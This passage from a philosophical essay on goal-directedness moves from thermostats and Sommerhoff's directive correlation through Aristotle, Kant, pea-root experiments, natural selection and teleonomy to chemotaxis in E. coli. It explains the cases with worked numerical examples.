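Accepting the compass weakened their position. A needle that swings to the north is much like the iron filings, and a piece of iron beside it will deflect it for as long as the iron stays there. Perry's test excludes both the needle and the weighted wheel, because neither offsets a lasting disturbance. Requiring negative feedback may not exclude them, because the force that returns a needle or a pendulum to its resting position also depends on how far it is from that position. In 1943 the requirement of an internal source of energy had excluded such cases. The stopped clock is easier to deal with, because the date did not influence when it stopped.

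Taylor answered them in a second paper, noting that Perry had examined virtually the same thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the governor among his examples. He held that purposive behaviour requires desire and belief, though he used both words very broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, for example, he counts as having believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. On this view, observing that a torpedo corrects its errors is not enough to show that it has a purpose.

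### Directive correlation

Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defines more exactly what it means for a response to fit its circumstances. He called this relation "directive correlation". The definition doesn't mention minds or signals, and it specifies which facts an observer has to establish.

The definition involves three successive times, *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂. An end state *G* occurs at *t*₂ and depends on two things at *t*₁, the response *R* and the state of the surroundings *E*. Both of these depend on some condition at *t*₀, which Sommerhoff called the coenetic (common) variable. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings, with respect to *G*, if, over some range of values of the coenetic variable, each value would produce its own pair of *R* and *E*, every such pair would lead to *G*, and combining *R* from one pair with *E* from another would not.

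In the heated room, the coenetic variable is the outside temperature. *E* is the rate at which the room loses heat at 20°C, *R* is the output of the heater, and *G* is a room temperature of 20°C some time later. Two outside temperatures give four combinations:

| Outside temperature | Heat lost at 20°C (*E*) | Heater output (*R*) | Room settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 1 kW | 1 kW | 20°C |
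| 0°C | 2 kW | 2 kW | 20°C |
| 10°C | 1 kW | 2 kW | 30°C |
| 0°C | 2 kW | 1 kW | 10°C |

With the thermostat, only the first two combinations occur. The other two are physically possible, because anyone could set a heater to the wrong output by hand. They show that the end state depends on matching the heater's output to the weather. The fixed heater gives 20°C on the milder day, but it is not directively correlated with the weather, because its output would have been the same on any other day.

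Seeing one successful match is therefore not enough to identify a directive correlation. The observer has to wait for the weather to change, or change the conditions herself. She can then also measure the range of conditions the adaptation covers. The 3 kW heater can match any outside temperature from 20°C, when it gives no heat, down to −10°C.

She must also say what the response is adapted *to*. Suppose a heater has its thermometer outdoors and gives 0.1 kW for every degree the outside air is below 20°C. Its output matches the weather as well as the thermostat's does, and it may start sooner, before the room has cooled. Perry called such responses "preparatory". One of his examples was a bird that starts flying south in the first cool of autumn and so avoids the winter instead of recovering from it.

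But the heater gets no feedback from the room. If someone props a window open, the room loses 0.2 kW per degree. When it is 10°C outside, the heater still gives 1 kW, and the room falls to 15°C. A thermostat inside the room would double the heat and hold 20°C. The heater with the outdoor thermometer is adapted to changes in the weather but not to open windows.

Directive correlation makes adaptation precise, but a boiling pot with a heavy lid suggests that it does not guarantee a goal. The flame under the pot determines both how fast steam forms and how far the lid rises, and someone could spoil the match between the two by holding the lid down. The lid's movement is therefore directively correlated with the production of steam. Perry's requirement of a reserve of energy would exclude the pot, because the steam lifts the lid. But it is hard to believe that the pot would acquire a goal if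 a pressure sensor and a small motor lifted the lid instead.

The heating system has the other two marks as well. Its sensor, switch and heater are co-adapted, since none of them can hold a temperature without the others. It also uses its surroundings selectively. It responds to temperature but not to light or noise, and it draws more fuel when the room loses heat faster, whereas a weakened magnet pulls less on its keeper. If the heating system has no goal, then even all three marks together are not enough to show that a process is goal-directed.

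### A goal that does not exist

A cat crouching at an empty mousehole is a problem for an account that defines a goal as a relation to another object, because there is no mouse for the cat to reach and no signal from a mouse to correct its behaviour. Taylor raised the difficulty, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed it in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959).

Nahas describes a similar case that Perry considered in 1918. Someone hunting for a pin need not be hunting for any particular pin, and can keep hunting when there is no pin to find. Perry compared the missing pin to a key that, if it existed, would fit a certain lock. An observer can thus describe the search by what would complete it.

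A thermostat's end state is a temperature, not an object, and the room may never reach it. At −20°C outside, the room needs 4 kW to stay at the set temperature of 20°C, but the heater can supply only 3 kW. The room settles at 10°C, just as it would with a fixed 3 kW heater, so an observer who watched only in such weather could not distinguish the thermostat from the fixed heater. If the outside temperature then rose to 5°C, the thermostat would cut the heat to 1.5 kW and hold the room at 20°C, while the fixed heater would warm it to 35°C. The thermostat had the same end state during the cold spell, but an observer could have discovered it only by changing the conditions.

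The same method works for the cat, since an experimenter can put a mouse in the hole. It works less well for an alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone. The experimenter could hand him a convincing fake and see whether he stopped looking, but this would show only that he stops when he has something he takes for the stone. It is hard to explain what "takes for" means without saying that he has a representation of the stone. Some searches therefore seem to require representations, but holding a temperature does not.

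Scheffler also asked how we can use an account based on feedback to identify one goal among several possible ones. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C also keeps the butter on the table soft. If someone puts the butter in the fridge, the heating carries on as before, so the system is not regulating the butter's softness. If a lamp next to the thermostat warms its sensor by three degrees, the room settles at 17°C. The system therefore holds the temperature of its sensor constant, and it holds the room at 20°C only when the two temperatures agree.

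### Borrowed purposes

The people in the room want it to be warm and do not care about the sensor. When the lamp makes the room cold, they say the heating is not working properly, although the thermostat is responding to its sensor as it always does. This suggests that the purpose of keeping the *room* at 20°C belongs to the people.

Thomson thought that this was true of machines in general. In *Adaptiveness and Purposiveness*, he granted that an intricate machine with safety valves looks purposeful, but argued that we credit the purpose to the maker and not the machine. Nahas similarly holds that the purposes of artefacts are extrinsic, because they come from a maker or user, and that such purposes could not exist unless some beings had purposes of their own. He also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who accused cybernetics of confusing *serving* a purpose with *carrying out* one.

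A safety valve supports their case. It can work in exactly the same way as the lid on a boiling pot. We say that the valve is there to keep the pressure safe because someone put it there for that purpose, but we don't say this of the lid.

Perry, writing in 1917, considered a thermostat's origin "accidental" to what it is. People happen to have designed such mechanisms, but he saw no reason why they could not have arisen in nature. Something of the kind did arise about two billion years ago at Oklo in Gabon, where uranium deposits became natural nuclear reactors. Groundwater kept the reaction going until the heat drove the water off. The reaction then died down, the rock cooled and the water came back. So Perry was right that such regulation does not need a designer. But few people would say that the deposits had the goal of limiting their own heat, and we are less tempted to speak of a goal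 at all when there is no designer.

A machine's behaviour can reveal its purpose even when that purpose comes from its user. A gun and a homing torpedo both get their purposes from the people who fire them. To find out what a gun is being aimed at, an observer has to consider the person aiming it, but with the torpedo she can move the target and see whether the torpedo turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant this difference when they called the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful, although the word misleadingly suggests that the purpose is the torpedo's own. Thomson's objection does not prevent an observer from finding out which end state a machine pursues, but it gives a reason to doubt that pursuing an end state is enough for having a goal.

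### Whether anything is good for a thermostat

Bedau would add that nothing is good or bad for the thermostat itself. Unlike a plant, it seems to have no interests that a room at 20°C could serve or an open window could harm.

Bedau still accepts that machines can belong to goal-directed systems. He counts a steam engine with a governor as goal-directed because the regulation benefits the people who use the engine. Even a marble in a bowl can be part of a goal-directed system if someone uses it to measure how stable a surface is. By the same reasoning, a thermostat qualifies when it keeps a family warm.

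Suppose, though, that the owner of a house dies and the heating holds the rooms at 20°C until the fuel runs out. The heat now benefits nobody. Bedau could still say that the system has a goal, because he allows that an intended benefit may be enough. But on his account, an identical system that arose by chance and benefited nobody would have no goal. No experiment would reveal this difference, so the observer would have to find out about the owner.

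Perry thought it would not be nonsense to call the temperature set on a thermostat "good", since the heating tends to maintain it, or to call an open window "bad". Using the words this way would let an observer discover what is good for a system by seeing what it maintains. But this usage is too broad to answer Bedau, because if a faulty thermostat kept a nursery at 35°C, 35°C would count as good.

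Perry did not regard the thermostat as purposive in the strict sense. He preferred to keep that word for behaviour that can change, and his reason applies to every system that *E* + *R* = *C* describes. In such a system the response depends on what the surroundings do, and the result stays constant. We can explain the response by the disturbance and the rule that connects the two. To say that the response occurs *because of* its result, we would have to show that it occurs when it leads to that result and not otherwise.

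A heat pump can warm or cool a room, which makes this easy to test. If an electrician connects one the wrong way round, the thermostat still switches it on when the room gets cold. The pump makes the room colder, and the thermostat keeps it running.

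## The oak tree and the fit of its parts

A thermostat may owe its purpose to the people who installed it, but nobody builds an oak or sets it to a target. If an oak grows for the sake of anything, its purpose must have another source. Aristotle thought living things have ends by nature, and that it would be absurd to deny this just because we never see them deliberate. He argued that art does not deliberate either, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the timber would turn into a ship by nature. His best comparison for nature was a doctor who treats himself, because the source of the change is in the thing that changes.

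Aristotle was answering an opponent who explained living things by necessity and coincidence. The opponent argued that rain does not fall to make the corn grow. Vapour rises, cools and comes down as water, and the corn happens to benefit. If the same rain rots the crop on the threshing floor, nobody supposes it fell to do that. Perhaps teeth are similar, and the front ones just happen to come up sharp and the back ones broad. Animals whose parts happened to fit would then have survived, while misfits such as the "man-faced" oxen imagined by the earlier philosopher Empedocles would have died out.

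Aristotle replied that coincidences are rare. He counted frequent rain as a coincidence at the height of summer but not in winter. Teeth come up sharp in front and broad behind in nearly every animal of the kind, so he concluded that this is not a coincidence, and he thought the only alternative was that it happens for an end.

An outcome can also be neither a coincidence nor a goal. Water freezes whenever it gets cold enough, yet Perry's argument about tendencies gives us no reason to think that it cools for the sake of freezing. Aristotle's argument from failure is harder to dismiss. A grammarian can misspell a word and a doctor can pour the wrong dose, and Aristotle regarded deformed animals as failures of the same kind. A stunted oak does seem to have gone wrong in a way that a misshapen lump of ice has not. But an observer who surveys a wood learns only that the stunted oak is unusual.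 An exceptionally healthy oak is unusual too, so she must already know what the growth is for before she can call either one a failure.

### Kant's tree

*Kant's Critique of Judgement* (1790) looks instead at how the parts of a tree depend on one another. Immanuel Kant provisionally proposed that a thing is a "natural purpose" if it is both cause and effect of itself, and he found that a tree meets this description in three ways. It produces other trees of its kind. It produces itself as an individual by growing, turning raw material into substances that its surroundings could not supply. Its parts also maintain one another. The tree makes the leaves, but repeatedly stripping them off kills it.

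He then replaced "cause and effect of itself" with two conditions. The parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another's form. A watch meets the first condition, as any well-designed machine does, but not the second, because one wheel moves another without having made it. A watch also does not replace a missing wheel, repair itself or produce other watches.

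Kant's second condition requires more than co-adaptation, which a watch and a heating system both have. The parts of an oak also build and feed one another. An observer can check this by cutting away a complete ring of bark, which stops sugar from the leaves reaching the roots. The roots starve, and the leaves then die for lack of water.

Kant did not infer that the tree really has a purpose. When someone builds a house to let, the idea of the rent is one of the causes of the house. People can understand how a whole determines its parts only in this way, with an idea of the whole coming first. Nobody has found such an idea in a tree, and Kant thought that the organisation of nature has, strictly speaking, "nothing analogous to any causality we know". He therefore called the concept of a natural purpose "regulative", not "constitutive". The concept can usefully guide a botanist to ask what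 each part contributes to the rest, but it does not establish what kind of cause produced the tree.

He also claimed that no human could hope to understand how mechanical causes alone produce even a blade of grass. He attributed this to the human understanding, which has to work from the parts to the whole, and allowed that a different kind of understanding might find a mechanical explanation sufficient. On his view, we have to *think* of the tree as having a purpose because its parts produce one another, but this doesn't establish whether it has one.

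### Growth as progressive adjustment

Kant's conditions concern relations inside the tree, while Perry described how a growing organism deals with its surroundings. Compensatory adjustment, as in a thermostat, returns a system to an earlier state. An acorn has never been an oak, so its growth is instead described as "progressive adjustment", in which the effect of the surroundings and the organism's response together produce the next stage of an orderly series.

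Perry illustrated this with Roman numerals for the surroundings and Arabic numerals for the organism. The first three columns below give his series, and the last shows what would happen if the organism always responded with 1.

| Surroundings | Response | Result | Result with a fixed response of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| III | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| V | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| II | +3 | 5 | 3 |

The surroundings vary in no particular order, but the results rise by one each time because the response makes up the difference. The series ends at 10, when growth is complete. After that the organism only maintains itself, and the sums become I − 1 = 0, II − 2 = 0 and so on.

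This partly answers Perry's own worry that growth tends towards death as much as towards maturity. Both are later stages, but an organism's responses favour only maturity. Cutting the flowers off a pea plant delays its death, and the plant responds by producing more flowers but does nothing to make up for the delay.

The formula fits an oak less neatly than an animal, because an oak has no definite final size. It may go on growing for centuries, and it grows broad in a field but narrow in a crowded wood. Only the general arrangement stays constant, with a trunk that holds leaves up to the light and roots that supply them. The observer therefore has to choose how broadly to describe the end state, and under a broad enough description, almost any tree would be a success.

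Perry excluded progressive adjustment from purpose in the strict sense for the same reason he excluded the thermostat. The tree responds because of the drought or the shade, and his formula gives no reason to add that it responds because of the oak it will become.

### Russell's marks of directive activity

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell thought that organisms show an observable "directiveness" that no lifeless system shares. Russell's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), an abridged chapter from a book of 1945, lists five characteristics that goal-directed activity normally has:

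1. It stops when it reaches the goal.
2. It usually continues if it has not reached the goal.
3. It can vary. If one method fails, another may replace it, and if several methods normally work together, one may do more when another does less.
4. It can reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings.
5. Conditions limit it but do not determine it.

Many of his examples concern growth. A waterlily leaf grows up to the surface of the water, spreads out there and stops. A potato in a dark cellar sends out long white shoots. Raymond Pearl and his collaborators cut away parts of canteloup seedlings' seed leaves, which store their food, and found that the more they removed, the faster the seedlings grew for their size. If a surgeon removes the lens from a newt's eye, a new one forms from the upper edge of the iris, a tissue that plays no part in forming an embryo's lens.

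An experimenter can test for the first mark by supplying the goal herself. When a rabbit loses blood, its bone marrow makes new red cells until their number is back to normal. When a rabbit receives extra blood, its body destroys the surplus. If an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly replaces the blood, neither response occurs. The response therefore depends on the number of red cells, and neither bleeding nor transfusion is enough to trigger it.

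Wound healing shows the third mark. The tissue under a wound contracts while skin cells spread across the surface. Russell quotes the surgeon Alexis Carrel as saying that if something prevents one of these processes, the other speeds up and the wound closes in the usual time.

Russell knew that reaching an end state proves little, since a stone rolling to the bottom of a hill also reaches one. He thought that organisms differ in their active persistence, which he traced to an "effort or striving" that is usually unconscious. An observer can see the persistence but not the striving. It is also unclear what his fifth mark excludes. A plant in poor soil may still flower at a fraction of its usual size, so the soil alone does not determine what happens, but the soil and the state of the plant together might.

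A modern heating system can show all five marks. Suppose a house has a heat pump and an electric heater that starts if the pump can't keep up. The heating runs until the room is warm enough, then stops. If the pump breaks down, the electric heater does more of the heating. If the pump can also cool, the room reaches 20°C whether it starts warmer or colder. An open window limits the system but doesn't determine the result by itself. Russell's marks therefore distinguish a growing tree from a rolling stone but not from this heating system.

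### Pea plants with divided roots

An oak takes in water, minerals, light and carbon dioxide. It is adapted to its surroundings even in the stricter sense, because a seedling's root bends downwards again if someone tips the pot. It is harder to test whether a plant uses its surroundings selectively, and peas are more convenient for this than oaks.

Experimenters can give one plant two separate supplies of nutrients by cutting the tip off a seedling's main root, so that two equal roots develop, and planting each root in its own pot. *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* (2010) describes such an experiment with 360 pea plants. Some pots received fertiliser at a steady 0.025, 0.125 or 0.225 grams per litre. In others, the concentration rose from 0.025 to 0.225 grams per litre or fell by the same amount. These five regimes give fifteen pairs, including pairs of the same regime,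 and 24 plants grew under each pair.

Peas can respond to a trend in their food supply as well as to its current level. In one experiment summarised in *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, they grew more roots in a pot that was poorer but steadily improving than in one that was richer but constant. Roots that grew only in proportion to the food around them at the time would not do this. Perry's migrating birds make a similar preparatory adjustment.

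Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016), asked whether plants also respond to how much a supply varies. They first confirmed that peas grow more roots in the richer of two pots. Then they gave both pots the same average level of nutrients, but kept it constant in one and varied it in the other. The plants grew for about three months before the researchers weighed the roots, as Ashley Taylor reports in *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average level was low, and more in the constant pot when it was high.

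Risk sensitivity theory, which biologists developed for animals, predicts this reversal. Suppose a plant needs five units of food to survive. If the constant pot supplies four, the plant will certainly die there, whereas a variable pot that supplies either nothing or eight gives it an even chance of surviving. If the constant pot supplies six and the variable one either two or ten, the plant does better in the constant pot.

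The peas' response to the same kind of variation changed with how well supplied they were, so it depended on need, unlike the magnet's. The observer can also describe the end state, a living and growing plant, without mentioning where the roots go. So the experiment is good evidence of selective use.

It is weaker evidence that the plants track risk. Dener and colleagues pointed out that some of the results may come from the way growth depends on nitrogen, both in each root and in the whole plant, without any mechanism that evolved to deal with variation. In an invented example, nutrient levels of 0, 1 and 2 produce 0, 1 and 4 units of root. A constant level of 1 then gives 1 unit, while alternating between 0 and 2 gives an average of 2. At higher levels, extra nutrients usually make less difference. If levels of 8, 9 and 10 produce 20, 23 and 24 units, a constant 9 gives 23, while alternating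 between 8 and 10 gives an average of 22. The apparent preference switches from the variable supply to the constant one, although nothing in the plant responds to variability itself.

Kacelnik was similarly cautious in Vice's *Plants Can Assess Risk Similar to Animals*, where he said that nobody yet knew whether pea physiology is specifically adapted to risk. He still thought it worthwhile to model peas' decisions like those of an intelligent agent. To test which explanation is right, an experimenter could measure the two growth curves separately and check whether they predict the whole effect.

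### Natural selection and co-adapted parts

Natural selection explains the tree's fitness without anything aiming at it. Oaks vary, seedlings tend to resemble the trees they came from, and some trees leave more surviving offspring than others. If deeper roots help seedlings survive dry summers, later generations will contain more trees with deep roots. Aristotle's opponent could explain why well-formed organisms survived and misfits died, but not why the survivors' offspring should be well formed too. Inheritance explains this regularity, which Aristotle thought chance could never produce.

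Co-adaptation seemed a greater difficulty, and in 1893 the philosopher Herbert Spencer and the biologist August Weismann argued about it in the *Contemporary Review*, where Spencer published *The Inadequacy of "Natural Selection"*. One of his favourite examples was the extinct Irish elk, with its enormous antlers. Heavier antlers are useless without a thicker skull, larger neck bones, stronger muscles and sturdier forelegs. Suppose that each of these five changes occurs independently in one animal in a hundred. Then all five will occur together in only one animal in ten billion.

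Spencer concluded that selection alone could not explain how the parts came to fit together. An elk that carried a heavier head would strengthen its neck and legs by using them, and he believed that its offspring would inherit some of the extra strength. The parts would then change together without needing a lucky combination of variations.

Weismann answered in *The All-Sufficiency of Natural Selection* with the example of ants. In some species, soldier ants have huge jaws, with large muscles to work them and a thick head to hold the muscles. These parts are as well matched as the elk's, but soldiers are normally sterile, so they can't pass on any changes that come from using their jaws. Selection can still act on their fertile parents, because a queen whose eggs develop into better soldiers will have a more successful colony. Spencer replied that feeding determines which caste an ant belongs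 to, and that ants could have inherited many of their features from ancestors that were not yet sterile.

Later biologists sided with Weismann about inheritance. Spencer's calculation also assumes that the parts have to change together. But antlers can become slightly heavier while the old neck can still support them, and a stronger neck then becomes an advantage. Spencer was right, though, that use strengthens an individual's parts. A young tree that sways in the wind grows a thicker trunk than one tied to a stake. So if an inherited change makes oaks taller, each tree will thicken its trunk to some extent, and selection can favour the taller trees without a second inherited change.

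Neither man needed to suppose that anything had aimed at making the parts fit. Selection undermines the inference from that fit to a designer who planned the oak, because it supplies another cause. It has less bearing on Kant's puzzle, because it works only on things that already grow and reproduce. How the leaves and roots of one tree build each other is a question for physiology.

### Fitness in both directions

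Fitness is a relation between an organism and its environment, so it can be studied from either side. Biologists had described how organisms suit their surroundings, whereas the biochemist Lawrence Henderson described how well the surroundings suit organisms in *The Fitness of the Environment* (1913). Water warms and cools slowly, so seas and lakes protect living things from sudden changes of temperature. Ice floats, so a lake freezes from the top and fish can survive underneath. Natural selection cannot have given water these properties, since water does not inherit anything.

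Water is fit to support life, but this doesn't show that supporting life is its goal. Kant considered a similar case. When the sea withdrew from parts of northern Europe, it left tracts of sand, which suit pines better than any other soil. He argued that we could regard the sand as existing for the pines only if the existence of pines were itself a purpose of nature, and that we can never settle whether it is by observing nature.

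A puddle also fits its hole exactly, because the water takes the shape of the hole. The writer Douglas Adams imagined a puddle that mistook this fit for proof that someone had made the hole for it.

An observer can try to find out which side adapts to the other by changing one side at a time. When she tips a potted seedling, the root bends, but water does not become a better solvent when a plant is short of it. A puddle also passes this test, because water takes a new shape in a new hole and the hole stays as it was. However, the puddle does not compensate for the change. Its shape follows the hole, while the root bends more or less depending on the tilt, so that it ends up pointing the same way. Adaptation in the loose sense is therefore not enough to show that a process is goal-directed. The stricter sense, which requires compensation, also covers the thermostat, and whether a thermostat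 is goal-directed is disputed.

Co-adaptation fails as a test of goal-directedness for a simpler reason, which is that things without goals can show it too. Three boulders that fall into a gully can wedge against one another so that removing any one brings down the other two, yet nobody would say that they have the goal of staying up.

Even when the fit has evolved, it may not serve the organism that displays it. An oak gall has a protective wall and a nourishing lining that suit the wasp larva inside. The oak grows the gall from its own tissue, but the wasp benefits. Okasha describes how an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip. A sheep is then more likely to swallow the ant, and the fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

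Okasha concludes from such cases that, in evolutionary theory, it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall end, its own fitness. He calls this unity of purpose. This unity can also break down without a parasite. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy the sperm bearing a Y. This reduces the male's supply of sperm but helps the X chromosome spread.

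### Teleonomy

Okasha argues that evolution as a whole is not heading towards anything, but that the organisms it has produced may still do things for the sake of ends. Selection therefore does not necessarily show that organisms only appear to have goals. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested that biologists call goal-directed systems "teleonomic", so that they could recognise an end without implying that it was a cause of the process leading to it.

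Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used the word some twenty years earlier, and that both men wanted to separate describing an end-directed process from explaining it. A biologist has to identify something as end-directed before she can ask whether selection explains it. If her description does not depend on any particular explanation, a successful explanation cannot show that it was false, just as physicists did not show that lightning was unreal by explaining it as an electrical discharge.

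This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that selection *removes* ends, but it assumes that the original description was correct. Hennig's notion of description is also very broad. He points out that "falling over" already refers to an end state, lying on the ground, and concludes that any description of a process is teleonomic. The description of filings moving to a magnet would then be teleonomic too, and the word would no longer mark what is special about an oak.

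Following a remark by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, he does usefully distinguish ends that an observer can see in an act from ends that lie beyond it. Someone who swings an axe to chop wood for the fire is chopping wood and making firewood, but she is not yet making a fire. Similarly, an oak that extends a root into damp soil is taking up water but not yet producing acorns, even if the water will later help it to do so. An observer can report the first kind of end from what the tree is doing now, but needs a theory about why the tree does it to report the second.

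The biologist Ernst Mayr defined teleonomic processes as those that owe their direction to a program, chiefly a genetic one. Hennig objects that this definition includes an explanation, so nobody could discover that teleonomic processes have some other cause. Okasha doubts that genomes are programs, since the activity of genes depends heavily on their surroundings. But he agrees with Mayr that a structure, such as a stag's antlers, can be for something without having a goal.

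Selection does not reliably reveal the goal of a process either. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright observed that experiments with lamps would show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant. According to Okasha, the behaviour probably evolved because of an advantage that comes with the light level, such as safety from predators. An observer who knew only that advantage could be wrong about what the plankton respond to.

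Okasha is not sure that goal-directed processes form a real kind. Thermoregulation, migration and the growth of an embryo work in very different ways, and people may group them together only because they all look like the pursuit of a goal. He thinks the best hope for a common feature is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal. For an oak, the genome would presumably have to represent the adult tree, and it is controversial whether genes represent anything of the sort. Okasha may therefore need a better theory of representation before he would count the oak's growth as goal-directed.

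### Ends grounded in self-maintenance

Organisational accounts locate the end in how the organism works now, without requiring a representation. This is close to Kant's view, but without his restriction, so the end is treated as real. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno gave a well-known version in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). An organism exists only because its own activity keeps producing the conditions it needs. Its parts therefore help keep it in existence, which matters to the organism itself, and maintaining itself is the end of its activity.

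A part has a function, on this account, if it helps to maintain the organisation and the organisation maintains the part. Oak leaves qualify because they supply sugar to the tree that grows them. The soil helps to maintain the tree, but the tree does not produce the soil in the relevant way, so holding up oaks is not a function of the soil. An observer can test these dependencies by removing a part and seeing what happens to the rest. She doesn't need to know the tree's history, and an oak that came together by chance would have the same functions.

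A candle flame is an awkward case because it helps to maintain the conditions of its own existence. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns and produces more heat, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Perry was right, though, that the flame does nothing to counteract a gust. Mossio and his co-authors exclude it by requiring an organisation whose distinct parts make different contributions and are produced by the system itself. This separates the oak from the flame, but it is not obvious why the line belongs there. If self-maintenance creates an end, we might expect the flame to have a very simple one. If self-maintenance isn't enough, adding more parts seems unlikely to create an end either.

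Reproduction raises a different problem, because an oak puts a great deal of material into acorns, which do nothing to keep that oak alive. Defenders of the approach can reply that the self-maintaining organisation extends across generations and that acorns help to maintain it. But then the goal no longer belongs to the individual tree that the observer is watching.

### The tree as an optimising system

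Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of possible configurations, its basin of attraction, into a smaller target set, even when disturbed on the way. The definition does not refer to functions or to the good of the system.

An oak fits the definition. The basin includes acorns that lie at different angles, seedlings in different patches of soil and saplings that have lost a branch to a deer. From any of these, the system tends towards the much smaller set of configurations that contain a mature oak. Fire or a long drought can push it out of the basin, and then no mature oak grows.

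Flint does not regard the tree as an agent. In the usual picture of an agent, one part of the world contains a goal and acts on the rest to achieve it. A builder, for example, is separate from the house he is building and would still be a builder without the bricks. With a tree, the thing that acts and the thing it changes are largely the same. This led Aristotle to compare nature to a doctor who treats himself.

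The definition also covers the marble in the bowl, so a system can meet it without having a goal in the sense at issue here. Flint suggests comparing the systems that meet it by how large a disturbance they withstand and whether a small change would redirect them to a different target. An oak withstands far more kinds of damage than a thermostat does. The thermostat is also easier to redirect, since turning a dial gives it a new target, while no comparably small change would make an acorn grow into a pine.

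## The bacterium that swims towards sugar

An oak or a pea plant takes weeks of growth to show what it selects, but the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* takes only seconds. It is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, swims by turning half a dozen thin filaments called flagella, and gathers where certain sugars and amino acids are most concentrated. This behaviour, called chemotaxis, looks like a simple search for food. By disabling single genes, researchers have found out exactly what the bacterium responds to.

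### How the bacterium climbs a gradient

In water that is the same everywhere, the cell swims fairly straight for about a second, which biologists call a run, then tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new direction. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, explains that the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forwards when they turn anticlockwise. When they turn clockwise, they work separately and the cell jerks about.

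Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured these movements in 1972 with a microscope that automatically followed a single cell. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces the track of a normal cell that made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its longest run lasted 3.57 seconds. A mutant that does not respond to chemicals swam for 7.2 seconds in a single run.

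Berg and Brown found that a run is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. If the average run lasts *τ* seconds, the chance that a run lasts longer than *t* seconds is therefore e^(−*t*/*τ*). With an average of one second, about 37 per cent of runs last longer than a second and 5 per cent longer than three. The new direction is also largely random, but biased towards the old one. The shortest tumbles turned the cell by 62 degrees on average, compared with 90 for a completely random choice.

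The cell cannot steer towards sugar, but when a run happens to take it towards a higher concentration, it becomes less likely to tumble, so the run lasts longer. Runs in the other direction last about as long as they would in uniform water. Suppose that runs towards the sugar average 1.5 seconds and runs away from it average 1 second. At 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second, one run of each kind takes the cell 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back, a gain of 10. Progress is slow because most runs point partly sideways. In Berg's computer simulation, cells drifted up the gradient at about 8 per cent of their swimming speed.

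This method requires the cell to respond to whether the concentration is rising, which it does by comparing the present concentration with that of the recent past. It could in principle compare the concentrations at its two ends, but a swimming cell always meets more molecules at the front, so the concentration would appear to rise whichever way it swam. Researchers fixed a cell to a glass surface by one flagellum, so that the motor turned the body, and gave it a very brief puff of the amino acid aspartate. Anticlockwise turning became more common for about a second, then less common than usual for about three seconds, and then returned to normal.

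The response at any moment therefore depends on the concentration over the last second minus the concentration over the three seconds before that. To simplify, suppose that each period counts as a plain average and that the concentration rises by one unit per second. The average for the last second is the concentration half a second ago, and the average for the earlier period is the concentration two and a half seconds ago. The difference is two units, and the run tends to continue. If the concentration is steady, the difference is zero, whether there is a lot of aspartate or a little. (Berg and Brown did find longer runs in a uniform solution of serine, another amino acid, so the comparison does not explain everything.)

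Brown and Berg tested the idea in 1974 by using an enzyme to produce an attractant, glutamate, evenly throughout the water, so that its concentration rose with time but was the same everywhere. The runs became longer whichever way the cells were swimming, because the cells respond to an increase in concentration. In ordinary water an increase usually means that the cell is heading towards the source, so an observer who had seen only cells in a gradient might have thought that they sensed where the food was.

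To make this comparison, the bacterium needs some record of the earlier concentration. Enzymes attach small chemical groups to the receptors and remove them again. This takes a few seconds, so the state of the receptors lags behind the concentration and provides that record. The mechanism includes no representation of future food. Mutants without these enzymes still respond to a puff of aspartate, but their response lacks the second, opposite phase.

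*E. coli* shows the other two marks. Its behaviour suits its surroundings, because a run of about a second is long enough to average out chance variations in the number of molecules it meets, and short enough that collisions with water molecules do not turn it far off course. Its parts also depend on one another. Hazelbauer (2012) counts six proteins inside the cell, five kinds of receptor in its membrane and four proteins that bind particular chemicals and pass the signal to a receptor. If the link between the receptors and the flagella is broken, the cell can still swim well but does not find the sugar.

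### Signal and benefit

Many biologists in the 1960s thought that bacteria sensed the energy they obtained from a chemical. If so, the bacterium would respond to something very close to the benefit itself. Julius Adler tested this in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), adapting a method from the 1880s. He filled a fine glass tube with a solution of one chemical, pushed it into a suspension of bacteria, waited an hour and counted the bacteria inside. A few thousand wander in even without an attractant, so he subtracted these from the total.

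Glucose attracted about 187,000 bacteria, but glycerol attracted none, although *E. coli* can live on it as their only source of energy. The cells break serine down into pyruvate, which they readily use, yet they gathered at serine and ignored pyruvate. They still swam towards attractants when pyruvate was present, so it did not interfere with their ability to respond.

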